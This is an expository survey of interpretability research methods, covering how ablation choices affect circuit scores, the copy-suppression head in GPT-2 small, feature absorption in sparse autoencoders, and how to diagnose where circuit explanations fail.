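In the same experiments, the circuit also scored consistently lower when the prompt named the indirect object first, as in "Mary and John", than when it named the subject first. The overall average hides this difference because it combines both orders.

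The choice of ablation method can by itself determine a circuit's score, as happened with a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the relevant activations in Pythia 2.8B with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, which is chance with three possible sports. With resample ablation it scored 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with resample ablation. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result doesn't refute them, but a reader who saw only the 0% could easily think it did.

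Error agreement has the same problem. For the hand-found IOI circuit, it was 15.2% under mean ablation, 40.6% under resample ablation and 10.0% when Zhang and colleagues used constants tuned to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. The size of the failure therefore depends partly on the method, but the failure appeared in all three cases, with error agreement at least 50 points below correct agreement.

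The choice of ablation method can change which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made variants of published circuits by swapping some components for others without changing the circuits' size. They compared each variant's average KL divergence with how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. For greater-than, the worse of two variants had the lower divergence in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. In those zero-ablation pairs, the variant with the lower divergence was on average 25.5 points worse at the task. Among circuits found by automated search, the worse circuit had the lower divergence in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs under resample ablation, depending on the search method.

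Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to ablation changing the inputs to the parts that remain. A circuit can therefore score well because it works with the replacement signals, rather than because it captures what happens in the intact model. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 misjudged cases, 96 of the rankings reversed. Their own measure is open to a similar doubt because it tests behaviour on new prompts under resample ablation, which gives that method an advantage over the others. It is also an average over 100 prompts, and GPT-2 small would make about one IOI error in a sample of that size.

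## Heads and features whose described role covers only part of what they do

A circuit is a hypothesis about one task. Researchers also make hypotheses about what a single component does on every input the model might process, usually as a label such as "this head suppresses copying". The failing subset is then the part of the component's activity that the label does not fit.

### A head that suppresses copying

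One of the most thorough studies of this kind concerns L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. It is one of the negative name movers, which work against the correct name in IOI. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined the head on ordinary web text and found a more general role, which has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
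2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues got some of their evidence from the weights alone, by multiplying the head's matrices with those that represent the vocabulary to calculate how the head would treat each token. They found that 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them. In real text, this was true of 78.2% of the tokens that received a large share of the head's attention.

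To measure how much of the head's effect the label explains, they deleted everything else the head does. Of the tokens the head can attend to, they kept the contributions of the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. Within each contribution they kept, they preserved only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. The share explained is

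$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{label}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}}$$

where $\overline{D}_{\text{label}}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model after this ablation, and $\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$ is the same average after mean ablation of the whole head. Both cover only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of its effect. The result was 76.9%.

### What the other quarter contains

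Limiting which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2% of its effect, while limiting what it wrote preserved 81.1%, so most of the missing quarter lies in what the head writes. Part of the loss arises because the ablation preserves only the push against the exact token the head attends to, and the head sometimes suppresses a related token more strongly. In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The label also fails on an identifiable subset, because many of the tokens that the head does not suppress are function words such as "of", "that" and "their".

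The 76.9% is less impressive than it sounds because the test is lenient. When McDougall and colleagues applied versions of the same ablation to other heads in the last three layers, many scored above 50%, though none scored higher than L10H7. The label explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in the model's prediction error, but 45% when measured by the absolute size of the change at each token. These figures differ because the head makes predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it improves, and the gains and losses cancel only in the first measure.

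The main test also leaves the head's attention unchanged, so it does not show that the label explains how strongly the head attends to each token. A stricter test recalculated the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that predicts that token. This preserved 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after adjustments for related words and for differences between tokens. Of 6,000 cases, 57 still had a large error, and in 39 of these the head had attended most to a capitalized word. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that their test missed some copy suppression, not that the head was doing something else. This is a plausible explanation for those 39 cases but doesn't account for the other 18.

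Even with these gaps, the general label explains behavior that the narrow one could not. When researchers remove the name movers from the IOI circuit, the negative heads have less to suppress, and this accounts for 39% of the model's recovery. Campregher et al., in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, found another label that was too narrow. Heads that seemed to promote facts over false statements in the prompt were suppressing copying in general, and strengthening these heads could also inhibit correct facts.

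### Precision and recall of a description

Many labels describe the text that activates a component rather than the component's effect on the output. Researchers usually choose these labels by collecting the inputs that activate the component most strongly and looking for what they have in common.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning about this method. It examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In a set of questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four datasets, the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct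 patterns each. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so its top examples can share a theme that does not hold elsewhere.

Precision and recall measure how well a description fits beyond the top examples. Let $E$ be the set of test inputs that fit the description, and $A$ the set on which the component is active. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

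Precision is low when the component stays inactive on inputs that fit the description, and recall is low when it is also active on inputs that do not fit. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is high only when both are high.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. Suppose the test set has pictures of two dogs, one cat and three animals that are not pets. The neuron is active only on the pictures of the dogs and the cat.

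| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.67 |

Precision alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog", which is too narrow, and recall alone cannot distinguish it from "animal", which is too broad.

### Testing GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

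In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from it and correlating the predictions with the real activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, a level only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each description, they built one set of sentences containing phrases that fit it and another containing text that activated the neuron.

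GPT-4's descriptions of neurons had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contained some information, but they often included inputs that did not activate the neuron and missed inputs that did. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

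Such descriptions can score well because the original test used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction $q$ of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the error is

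$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

For $q = 0.1\%$, this is about 0.5%. A test that draws examples from the description would include "2001" half the time and give a precision of 0.5.

Some descriptions are too vague to have a definite precision. It is unclear whether "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and more than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". We can't identify the inputs on which a description fails until we decide what it covers.

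A description that fits a neuron's activity can still be wrong about its function. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, which copy the activations of a group of neurons from one prompt into another. For example, they checked whether activations from "The year after 2000 is" changed the model's answer on "The year after 2023 is" to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer in this way.

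### Features that stay inactive on particular words

One reason why neurons are hard to label is that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate these directions. It turns an activation vector $a$ from the model into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector:

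$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, also called a feature, and each latent has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training typically minimizes $\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{sparsity}(f)$, which favors accurate reconstruction with few active latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to what the model does.

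*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies latents that seem to identify a word's first letter. In one autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It is active on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085 is active on variants of "short". Its direction is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as latent 6510's, but it is about five times as active, so it supplies a similar amount of first-letter information.

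Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. Setting latent 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one's role. Absorption lowers the precision of the label "starts with S", as defined above. (Chanin and colleagues call this low recall because they treat the latent as a predictor of the letter.)

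This happens because of the sparsity term, which penalizes total activity. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short". Suppose they are perpendicular and have length one, and that the token "short" produces $p + c$. With one latent for each direction, both must be active at strength 1, so the total activity is 2. If the second latent instead has the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, it alone can reconstruct the token at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the token perfectly, so training favours the second because its total activity is lower. The first latent still works on other S words but is inactive on "short".

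Chanin and colleagues simulated four artificial features, and their autoencoder learned one latent for each when the features occurred independently. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature became inactive whenever the more specific feature was present. They found this effect, called absorption, in every language-model autoencoder they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

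### Attempts to prevent absorption

The main remedy so far is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train the first few latents to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on, adding up the errors:

$$\sum_{m} \left\| a - \left(W_{\text{dec}}^{(1..m)} f_{1..m} + b_{\text{dec}}\right) \right\|^2$$

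In an ordinary autoencoder, a latent for female names may stop firing on "Lily" once a separate "Lily" latent exists, which is an example of absorption. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, if the general latent is in the smallest group and the "Lily" latent is not, this gap makes the smallest group's reconstruction worse, so training favors absorption much less. In a simulation, the general latents stayed active alongside the specific ones. Absorption also fell on Gemma 2 2B, though reconstruction was slightly less accurate.

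Two other papers report reducing absorption by changing the training in different ways. *C²R* (2026) traces absorption to applying the sparsity penalty to each input separately, and adds a penalty for inconsistent use of latents across inputs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of co-occurring words in the training text. According to *HiPACE* (2026), Matryoshka variants were strongest at moderate sparsity on the SAEBench benchmark, so this remedy does not work equally well at every setting.

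A feature can still be inactive on text that fits its label after absorption has been reduced. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then measured how often the feature was active on them (its sensitivity). Of 1,347 features that had scored well for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters reviewed a sample of the new texts that failed to activate their feature and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. The figure for real examples was 83%, so poor imitations don't explain the result. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got wider, including Matryoshka ones.

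### What a label that covers three quarters supports

The 76.9% figure for L10H7 measures how much of the head's total effect copy suppression explains, not the share of inputs on which the label is right. On web text, removing everything the head does except copy suppression changes the model's predictions about 23% as much, in KL divergence, as removing the head's whole direct effect. A label could score 75% by explaining everything on a tenth of the tokens and nothing on the rest, if that tenth accounted for three quarters of the effect. For L10H7, coverage rises to 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where the head matters most, so the label is better than average there.

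The figure also doesn't show what the remaining quarter is. It could be a second role, a slightly different version of the labelled one, or the component's part in a task that several mechanisms share. Researchers have to examine the cases to find out, as McDougall and colleagues did with related words and function words.

Suppose a feature is inactive on a quarter of the test inputs that fit its label. If those inputs are scattered randomly, the feature will likely be active on at least one of several relevant passages. If they all contain the same absorbed word, adding more passages with that word won't make the feature more likely to be active. The feature's activity can then be good evidence that the concept is present, even though its inactivity is poor evidence that the concept is absent.

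A useful label therefore specifies the kind of text, the effect measured and the known exceptions. For L10H7, it might read: "On web text, this head's main direct effect is to lower the logits of tokens the model is about to repeat, and often those of related words, but the head suppresses many function words only weakly."

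## Whether a failure shows the hypothesis wrong, incomplete or badly tested

Failure on a subset of inputs doesn't by itself show why the hypothesis and the network disagree there. The researchers may have left out something the mechanism responds to. A different mechanism may operate on those inputs. The stated algorithm may be wrong for every input, even where it gives the same answers as the network. Or the test may have caused the disagreement, because ablating parts of the network changed what the remaining parts receive.

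These diagnoses call for different responses, and different observations support them.

| Diagnosis | Observation that would support it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | Restoring one omitted signal removes the failure, while restoring others does not | Add the input to the hypothesis |
| Another mechanism | The circuit fails on these inputs, and a circuit found on these inputs fails on the rest | Narrow the scope and study the second mechanism |
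| Wrong algorithm | On inputs where the hypothesis fits, an intervention that separates it from a rival favours the rival | Replace the algorithm |
| Faulty test | The mismatch changes with the ablation method, while the inputs and the hypothesis stay the same | Repair the test and run it again |

The repaired IOI circuit is good evidence that the original circuit lacked an input, because restoring heads that carry information about the object corrected far more errors than random additions did.

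Evidence of another mechanism is harder to get. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes finding one circuit for each of two variants of a task and testing each circuit on the other variant. A transfer counts as a failure only if the transferred circuit performs worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. Of 136 pairs of variants, across four tasks and three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. For IOI alone, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. Failure in both directions is the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms, while failure in only one is ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may share some parts.

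Removing parts and watching for a change is a less reliable test. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such comparisons can miss causes that are each enough to produce the same effect. They can also lead researchers to credit a part with a role it doesn't normally play. For example, the IOI backup heads take over when researchers disable the name movers, but this doesn't show that they take over on any ordinary prompt.

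A wrong algorithm can be hard to notice when it gives the right answers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that a model answered correctly, and the circuits clustered by prompt format. When the subject comes before the indirect object, as in "John and Mary", the model tags the indirect object as the "second item in a parallel pair". The three-step IOI algorithm has no such tag and reaches "Mary" only by eliminating "John". The tag suggests that the algorithm is incomplete even for prompts where it predicts the answer, but doesn't refute it, because the model may use the tag alongside elimination.

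Several diagnoses can be true of the same failure, as happened when researchers tested the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat both names.

### Prompts that repeat both names

Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to an IOI prompt produces the DoubleIO format, in which the indirect object occurs twice. In the TripleIO format, it occurs three times.

The IOI algorithm should fail on both formats, because it discards both names and has nothing left to output. The description of the heads implies much the same. The duplicate-token heads should flag the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads should then reduce the name movers' attention to both. If the two effects were equally strong, GPT-2 small would have no preference between the names.

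When the prompt repeats "Mary", the model still prefers that name, though less strongly. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 1.23 on these prompts, against 3.55 on ordinary ones, and the probability of the indirect object fell from 0.49 to 0.36. Repeating the subject once more instead raised the logit difference slightly, to 3.64. The algorithm therefore correctly suggests that repeating "Mary" should hurt, but it can't explain why most of the model's answers remain correct.

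Later researchers ran the original circuit on all three formats and divided its average logit difference by the full model's. The ratio was 0.895 on ordinary IOI prompts, 1.285 on DoubleIO and 2.586 on TripleIO.

A circuit is meant to reproduce the model, so a score above 1, which means the circuit's preference for the correct name is stronger than the model's, is an error just as a score below 1 is. A researcher who only checks whether the circuit reaches 80% of the model's performance would miss this error and pass the circuit on all three formats. The circuit misses the model's preference by 10.5% of its size on ordinary prompts and by 158.6% on TripleIO. A circuit with no preference at all would score 0 and miss by 100%, so by this measure it would be closer to the model on TripleIO than this circuit is.

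Part of the rise probably comes from the denominator, since the model's preference shrinks when "Mary" occurs more often. The rise is still a failure of the circuit, because the circuit's preference should have shrunk in proportion.

### How the test gave the circuit an easier problem

The ablation turned out to be the cause. The IOI hypothesis lists heads and the positions at which they act, based on prompts in which "Mary" occurs once. It includes the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John" but not at a second "Mary", so when researchers isolate the circuit, they replace what those heads write at the second "Mary" with averages.

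The ablation blocks the signal that "Mary" is a repeat but not the same signal about "John". Wang and colleagues found that in the intact model, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second occurrences of both names. In the isolated circuit, these heads can detect only the repeat of "John", so they turn the name movers away from that name alone. The ablation has in effect changed a DoubleIO prompt back into an ordinary one and revealed the answer.

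This effect is called S2 hacking, after the usual label for the second mention of the subject. It appears only on the altered prompts, because ordinary prompts contain no second "Mary" to block. The circuit's overshoot therefore comes from a faulty test, and its correct choices on these prompts are not evidence that it explains how the model chooses the correct name.

The same researchers then searched for new circuits on each altered format and found that these contained every component of the original. The new circuits shared 92% of their edges with the original for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, and the differences were extra edges from the added tokens. This is evidence against another mechanism, which would probably have used different heads. It supports the diagnosis that the original circuit was missing an input. That circuit had no connection from a second "Mary" because no prompt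 in the original dataset had one.

Overlap is only indirect evidence, however, because two circuits can share connections and use them differently. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the median edge overlap between two circuits was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. The overlaps for DoubleIO and TripleIO are much higher, but the figures are hard to compare directly because researchers select edges differently.

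Adding the missing edges also doesn't explain why the model still favours "Mary" if it detects that both names are repeats. Detecting a repeat and suppressing it may be separate operations. *Detection Without Suppression* reports evidence for this from 15 training runs, in which accuracy on IOI fell below chance before recovering. During this dip, a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy from Pythia-160M's activations whether a name was a repeat, while the model's IOI accuracy was 41%. The classifier's result is weak evidence by itself, because it reached about 89% even on a network with random weights.

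Replacing the second mention of the subject with a name that wasn't a repeat improved the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and worsened it by 4.13 after recovery. The repeated name therefore pushed the model towards the subject at first and away from it later. A model could also detect both repeats in a DoubleIO prompt but suppress one more than the other, although these experiments didn't test such prompts.

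The IOI hypothesis's claim that these heads matter still holds on the doubled prompts, since the new circuits reuse all of them. But the original circuit needs extra connections to be sufficient on these prompts. The rule "discard any name that occurs more than once" is false as a general account of GPT-2 small, because the model usually outputs a name here that the rule would discard.

### Whether a failure outside the scope counts

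When a hypothesis fails on doubled names, its defenders can reply that it never covered them and still holds on the original templates. Critics can answer that the hypothesis contained a mistake from the start, which the failure revealed.

Critics have in mind cases like this one. A network has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It copies the first input to a middle unit and then to the output, and the second input has no effect on the output. Suppose the two inputs are always equal in the data, and a researcher proposes that the second input sets the middle unit, which sets the output.

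| Inputs | Intervention | Network's output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | set the middle unit to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | set the middle unit to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | none | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows cover every case the data allow, and the hypothesis predicts all of them correctly, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The last two rows show that the hypothesis is nevertheless wrong about the cause, even when the inputs are equal.

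One reply is that narrow explanations are legitimate if they state the conditions under which they hold. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all their inputs, and people can easily construct exceptions. If every exception refuted an explanation, no one could explain typical behaviour. On this view, the researcher in the puzzle should add the condition that the two inputs are equal. The critic answers that this condition makes the predictions correct but not the explanation, because the second input still has no effect on the output.

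A second reply is that an explanation can always fail outside its scope. For any explanation that is correct on a finite set of inputs, somebody can build a network that works identically on that set but has an extra branch that activates on one new input and adds 1 to the output. The explanation fails on the new input but is still correct on the original set.

The two examples differ in which mechanism produces the output on the new inputs. In the puzzle, the same path produces the output inside and outside the scope, so the new inputs reveal what that path was doing all along. In the second example, the failure comes from a branch that was inactive inside the scope. A failure outside the scope therefore counts against the explanation inside it to the extent that the same mechanism operates in both. The DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits reuse every head of the original circuit, so those prompts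 are also evidence about what the heads do on ordinary prompts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a way to describe what such evidence changes. Their example is the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and a psychologist proposes that she checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace the faces, with no change except to the objects being compared.

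If a subject who can judge sameness among the original objects fails on arrows, the failure would be taken to show that the original test did not measure the general ability. The internal state that seemed to represent sameness would represent at best "sameness within some limited domain". The failure changes the description of that state, which may still have the proposed effect when the subject judges the original objects.

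Geiger and colleagues concede to defenders of narrow explanations that it is hard to see what more anyone could demand than a causal match between system and algorithm when explaining one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time. But they argue that researchers almost never have such a limited aim, because researchers see only a sample of behaviour, want to know what the system will do after more training, and define their tasks loosely.

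A causal match alone is not reliable evidence that an algorithm describes how a network works. A mathematical proof shows that if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated mappings between a network's states and an algorithm's variables, any network that solves a task and meets some minimal conditions implements every algorithm for that task. These mappings are so contrived that experimenters had great difficulty finding them, even knowing that they existed. Correct predictions on new inputs help to distinguish an algorithm that reflects how the network works from one that depends on a contrived mapping.

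This argument is a reason to describe the IOI heads by what they do across several prompt formats, though one description doesn't have to cover every format. Wu and colleagues note that a task can have an unlimited number of templates and that a comprehensive circuit "may be an unattainable goal".

### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how often a good fit on familiar inputs carries over to new ones. They replaced parts of networks with the kind of simplified versions researchers use to understand what an attention head does.

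Two-layer transformers were trained to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After "([]", for example, only the round bracket can be closed. The networks appeared to work out the nesting depth in the first layer and use it in the second to attend to the most recent bracket that was still open. They were almost perfect at predicting closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners, even in arrangements absent from the training data. On sequences nested more deeply than those in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

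Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first kept only the few directions along which the head's queries and keys varied most. The second sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. Both were based on 1,000 training sequences. The third used no data and moved all the attention to the position that already received the most.

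The simplified network with only four directions gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but its predictions differed considerably on unfamiliar ones, where the original still did well. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Forecasts based on these versions would therefore have underestimated how well the original network performed.

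The version that attended to a single position matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes attended most to the correct bracket but also to others, which could lead to a wrong answer. The isolated IOI circuit also did better on doubled names than the network it was meant to explain.

The first two simplifications resemble explanations that are missing an input. Friedman and colleagues found that these simplifications captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions the network needed on harder sequences. Including deeper sequences when choosing the clusters might help, but it wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a property can matter for the answer and still account for little of the variation in the activations.

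A second experiment used four-layer networks trained to predict the next character in Java functions. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, looking only at characters the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap in agreement, perhaps because other features of human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next.

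The gap depended strongly on what the network had to predict. It was small for spaces and keywords and larger for closing brackets and repeated names. Simplifying one head, which seemed to be an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. An average over all characters would have obscured these differences.

Because these networks were small and each simplification affected one component or layer, the results don't establish how large the gaps would be for a whole circuit in a current language model. But they show that researchers can't tell from a close match on the training distribution alone whether an explanation will hold on other inputs, or whether it will overstate or understate the network's performance there.

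### The assumptions needed to extend a claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers need causal assumptions to generalise a finding beyond the prompts they tested. They ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would measure it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of rival explanations they cannot tell apart with the available evidence.

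In the two-input puzzle, "the first input drives the output" and "the second input drives the output" belong to the same equivalence class while the inputs are equal. The evidence supports only the claim that at least one input drives the output. Adding the condition "when the inputs are equal" doesn't separate the two hypotheses, so the researcher must also weaken the claim about the cause or find a case in which only one input changes.

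The original IOI templates had the same problem. Wang and colleagues needed altered sentences to tell whether the S-inhibition heads were using the repeated name or its position.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

- An association: certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
- An intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts.
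- A counterfactual: on one particular prompt where the model complied, a specific change would have made it refuse.

An intervention that works on the tested prompts doesn't show that the researcher has found the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the same intervention will work against new jailbreaks. To extend the result, the researcher must assume that whatever produces the effect stays the same in the new setting. Research on transportability studies when such assumptions allow an effect to carry over.

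In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. A common example was describing the effect of a patching experiment as the discovery of "the circuit". The estimate depends on how readers interpret words such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues present it as a sign of unsettled terminology, not a count of false findings.

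Some researchers favour a more practical standard and accept an explanation if it helps with a well-chosen test task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in the setting that matters. This is a sound objection to relying on a single test, but so far their own framework mainly helps to find untested assumptions. They leave open whether transportability criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will affect.

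## What counts as a second mechanism

To conclude that a model works differently on a failing subset, researchers have to show that the circuit found there does something different from the original circuit. A search on the subset will usually return a different circuit, but two searches on the same kind of input can also return different circuits.

### Copying rare and common words

Makou and colleagues varied the inputs within a single task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten other words, followed by the same five words again. The model should then copy the target. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words occur in the Pythia models' training text. A fifth sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran the ACDC search three times per condition, with fresh samples of words, on each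 of five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialized, since two from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. Makou and colleagues measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. The gap was at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, but it was statistically reliable in all five. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words also had more edges.

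To find out whether these differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started from the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. Let $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ be the resulting gain in accuracy on that band, and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ the average gain on the other conditions. Then

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}}$$

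If the added edges handled rare words in a special way, they should help much less on common ones, and the ratio of the two gains should be low. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97.0%. The same number of random edges added only 1 point. Pythia-70m, which was already poor at the task, had the lowest transfer efficiency of the five models, at 81.4%. Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute.

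Most of the circuits' performance came from edges shared by several conditions. Edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b, but edges found in three or more recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Band-specific edges were mostly products of a particular search, since 87% to 93% of them appeared in only one of the three searches on their band.

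These results depend on keeping only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. Doing so in Pythia-1.4b raised the accuracy of the all-condition core by 85 points, so a circuit scored this way could appear to transfer when it doesn't.

Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rarer-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On a second task, matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, the rarer-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which supports their explanation.

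They also ran interchange interventions, replacing the residual stream at the final position with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the models represent the answer in the same format for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that they find it in the same way.

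A small difference between bands may remain. The added edges helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 points more than they helped the other bands. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also left the larger models close to chance, so there was little to measure. Under mean ablation the advantage was not statistically significant, yet transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4b fell to 66%. The models' predictions also settled in later layers for rare words, and Makou and colleagues could not identify why.

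Their conclusion covers one family of models, two tasks and one way of varying the inputs. Their circuits also include or exclude an edge at every token position at once, so the transfer test could miss cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions.

### A control with two real rules

Failing to find separate mechanisms is informative only if the tests would have detected them. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. After the other, it has to take the token it is asked about, ignore the rest of the prompt, and look up that token's partner in a table it memorized during training.

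Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads from the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorized table, and removing the MLPs from those layers did the reverse. Makou and colleagues therefore knew that the two rules relied on different parts before searching for circuits.

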